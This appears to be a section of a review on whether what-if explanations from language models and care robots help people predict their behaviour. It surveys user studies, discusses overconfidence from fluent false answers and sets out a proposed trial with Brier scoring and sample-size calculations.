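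Even if a language model's explanations of its own answers are unfaithful, they might help people predict it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They guessed first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

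| | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Correct predictions when the follow-up changed a basic assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by about 15 correct answers in 700, while confidence rose by more than a point. Some of that increase in confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice, since the explanation always came second. Even so, an owner who became this much more confident after such a small improvement would rely on the robot too much.

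The second row matters most for robots because its follow-ups, which had the form "if A were not B but C, would …?", are close to "what would you do if …?". People did worse than chance on them. The volunteers' comments suggest that the explanation often didn't help because it concerned the original case and left out the condition that had changed.

Explanations appeared to help much more when language models replaced the volunteers. A weaker model's predictions improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so language models are poor stand-ins for people in these tests. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, so a robot's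 owner may not get the benefit they measured.

### What people like

In many studies, researchers ask people which explanations they like. This is quicker than testing what people have learned. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings of confidence or understanding measure only people's opinions, and they call for measures of what people can do with an explanation.

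Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people about six puzzling events in a smart home or office, such as unexpected behaviour by a lamp or speaker. For each event, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. They had no clear overall preference between the two types of explanation. They tended to prefer the causal explanation when they were short of time, and the counterfactual one when they wanted to change what had happened. They rated the language of causal explanations higher (4.24 against 2.94 on average), but the content of counterfactual explanations slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53).

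Before each scene, the researchers reminded participants that all the explanations were correct. This was reasonable for a study of preferences, but it meant participants did not have to judge whether an explanation was true, which is the main concern for a robot's owner. The study also did not test whether participants could predict the building's behaviour afterwards.

The two types of explanation also contained different facts. In one scene, the lights were at 70 per cent. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual explanation was that the lights would be at full brightness if a device were connected to the projector. Someone who read only the causal explanation would have no reason to expect the lights to brighten when a colleague connected a laptop to the projector. A ranking can't show which fact would have helped people more with their next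 prediction.

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) had 228 online workers rate the usefulness of explanations from 0 to 10. The workers preferred answers to "why did you not do that?" over answers to "why did you do that?" But the two types of question were asked about different situations, which may explain some of the preference. The answers to "why not?" also contained more information because they compared two actions.

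How people rate explanations and how well they perform with them can differ in either direction. In van der Waa and colleagues' first experiment, rules made people feel that they understood the system better, but this feeling had essentially no correlation with how well they predicted the system ($r = -0.007$). In AIhub's interview *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ulrike Kuhl describes a game in which players repeatedly chose plants to feed a pack of aliens, and a learned model decided whether the pack grew. Some players occasionally learned which choice would have given a better result. They outperformed the other groups, and were better at identifying which plants mattered than players who had learned only what would have been worse. Yet they rated their experience no higher than players who had received no explanations.

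Kuhl's players had to control the system, which is a different skill from predicting it. But they could try out each explanation in the next round, whereas visitors to the entrance hall read theirs once and left. This may partly explain why counterfactual explanations worked in the game.

A manufacturer that chose its robot's answers by customer satisfaction could pick ones that don't help people predict the robot, or drop ones that do. Customers' preferences still matter, because an owner who finds the answers tiresome will stop asking.

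### Letting people choose the questions

In all of these studies, the researchers or their program chose which counterfactuals people saw. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which people asked a robot their own what-if questions over several turns and then took a forward-prediction test.

*Understanding Your Agent* (2023) comes closest to testing whether the answers help people predict an agent's behaviour. Ten people saw what a software agent had done and an explanation of it, then had five minutes to ask a language model about it, and some of their questions were counterfactual. They found the conversation helpful when the agent had surprised them by exploring before it pursued its goal, and unhelpful when it had done what they expected. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), a smaller version with five people, found the same pattern. Participants in both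 studies rated helpfulness but did not have to predict anything. The earlier study also counted factual errors and false assumptions in the generated explanations, but readers could find an explanation helpful without noticing its errors.

The pattern is still encouraging, because an owner's mental model is wrong in just the cases where the robot surprises her, and follow-up questions could help most then. But surprise can't prompt her to ask about a fall that hasn't happened yet.

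People may also need encouragement to ask what-if questions. Marfil and colleagues cite several studies showing that people who question a robot's plan ask contrastive questions, and they describe understanding as the result of repeated questions and answers. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes one way to find out what people would ask. Its participants watched animated plans repeatedly and wrote down questions until they had no more. Those plans had already been carried out, which naturally prompts "why?", but someone about to live with a robot might ask more about what will happen.

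Researchers could also borrow from work on a program that answers questions about pictures. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) showed some participants two altered versions of a picture, with the program's answer for each. The participants then predicted its answer for a new picture. The counterfactual answers were correct because they came from running the program on the altered pictures. The researchers chose the alterations in this study, but a robot's owner could choose her own.

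### When a fluent answer is wrong

A false answer does more damage than no answer if the owner would otherwise have been unsure. A woman who doesn't know whether her robot would call for help probably keeps an alarm pendant within reach. If the robot fluently but wrongly tells her it would call an ambulance, she may leave the pendant in the bedroom.

Everyday experience corrects some of a user's false beliefs about the robot. If it wrongly says that it will stay out of the kitchen at breakfast, she will find out the next morning. If it gives a false answer about what it would do if she fell, she may not find out until she falls. Answers are most useful when she has no chance to observe the behaviour herself, but that is also when errors last longest.

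One false answer can also spoil many predictions if she extends it to other emergencies, such as a stroke.

A simple calculation shows how reliable the answers have to be. Let $a_0$ be the share of new situations in which she predicts the robot correctly before asking. Let $a_T$ be that share after a true answer and $a_F$ after a false one. If a proportion $f$ of the robot's answers are true, asking improves her predictions on average only if

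$$f > \frac{a_0 - a_F}{a_T - a_F}.$$

Suppose she predicts the robot's behaviour correctly 60 per cent of the time, and a true answer raises this to 70 per cent while a false one lowers it to 40. The robot's answers would then improve her predictions overall only if more than two-thirds of them were true. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for robots. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although expecting help that never comes is far worse than expecting none and getting it. Answers to questions about falls would therefore have to be true much more often.

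Evidence from other systems suggests that people do worse with a system when they have false expectations of it. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) found that, among people using a system that could only look up single answers, those who expected a conversation over several turns did worse than those who did not. The study's largest effects appeared where expectations did not match the system's behaviour.

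Even a true explanation can lead people to trust a system too much. In their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues tested another 45 people on a version of the insulin system that was right in only two-thirds of cases. Some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it advised a higher dose for heat above 31 degrees when the correct limit was 26. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could discover the system's mistakes. People who saw explanations still followed its advice more often than people who saw none, and they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

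The explanations accurately described how a faulty system had reached its advice. Similarly, a care robot might truthfully explain that it would wait ten minutes before calling for help because most people get up by themselves. The owner might accept this when she ought to complain to the manufacturer. An explanation can accurately describe a controller whose policy is bad, so someone has to judge the policy separately.

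People can also draw a false conclusion from a detail that only sounds relevant. In one example from the GPT-4 study, an explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison was persuasive but did not determine GPT-4's answer. In such cases, some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

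A robot can reduce these risks by stating what its answer assumes, and by saying "I don't know" when its rollouts give different results. But designers would have to test whether such warnings work, because participants in the insulin experiments had plenty of reason to doubt the system and the explanations still made them more likely to follow its advice.

### A trial that would decide the matter

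A test of whether what-if answers build accurate mental models would need a robot whose behaviour people can't simply guess. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that their insulin system was too intuitive for explanations to add much. A suitable care robot might hesitate in dim light, or ignore a person on the floor if she had sent it away twice.

The researchers would randomly divide participants into three groups, each with 20 minutes to learn about the robot:

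- **Askers** put their own what-if questions to it, with as many follow-ups as they like. A program obtains each answer from the controller, or from a rollout if the answer covers several steps.
- **Readers** each read one asker's questions and the robot's answers, without asking anything.
- **Watchers** see the robot go about its ordinary work.

Comparing askers with watchers shows whether the function is worth having, since an owner can always learn by watching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which people taught a real robot arm after hearing an explanation of what it was unsure about, after watching its current behaviour, or with no guidance. The study measured how well they taught, but not how well they predicted the robot's behaviour. Comparing askers with readers shows whether choosing the questions adds anything to hearing the answers. A fourth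 group could watch recordings of unusual situations, including falls. If this group did as well as the askers, a manufacturer could supply a video instead of the function.

Before anyone asks a question, the researchers write 20 test situations and keep them secret. Some should resemble the situations people are likely to ask about, and others should not. If someone asks about one of them, the researchers score that situation separately, because a correct prediction would show only that the person remembered the answer.

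For each situation, participants give a probability $p$ that the robot will do a particular thing, such as call for help within a minute. The researchers then run the robot and set $o$ to 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The penalty is $(p - o)^2$, known as the Brier score. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, and always states 60 per cent confidence in her prediction, has an average penalty of 0.24. If she states 90 per cent confidence with the same accuracy, her average penalty rises to 0.33. The Brier score would therefore detect answers that made people more confident without making them more accurate, which a count of correct predictions would miss.

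The researchers also have to check every answer the robot gave by staging the situation the asker described. They could run most of these checks in a simulator if they repeated a sample with the real robot. This would show how often the answers were true, but not how much harm the false ones did, because people who asked harder questions would probably get more false answers. To measure the harm, the researchers could randomly replace some true answers with equally fluent false ones. They should do this only with a simulated robot that nobody depends on, and tell participants the truth afterwards.

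The trial needs far more data than one prediction per person. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference $\Delta$ between two groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores. With scores as spread out as those in the entrance hall ($\sigma = 0.9$), detecting a gap of 0.2 would take about 320 people per group, ten times as many as took part. Asking more questions of each person helps a great deal. Suppose people predict about 60 per cent of situations correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 points between individuals, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points. They would need about 1,500 people per group with one question each, but only about 135 with 20.

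Some participants should be older or disabled people who might live with such a robot, since students in an entrance hall may read and remember its answers differently. Everyone should take a second test a month later, because an owner may need an answer long after hearing it.

Besides predicting single actions, it is useful to be able to identify a robot's goal or the cause of its failure. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people to work out which goal an agent was pursuing in a version of Pac-Man, because such agents learn to maximise reward over a whole episode. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether its 70 participants could find the cause of an agent's failure. A care-robot trial could include a few questions of both kinds, such as whether the robot prioritises finishing its cleaning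 over checking on a silent resident.

If askers predicted the robot's behaviour in the test situations better than watchers did, and were no more overconfident, that would be good evidence for the central claim that what-if answers help people predict that robot. If askers predicted no better but felt more certain, the designers should withhold the what-if function until they had found out why.
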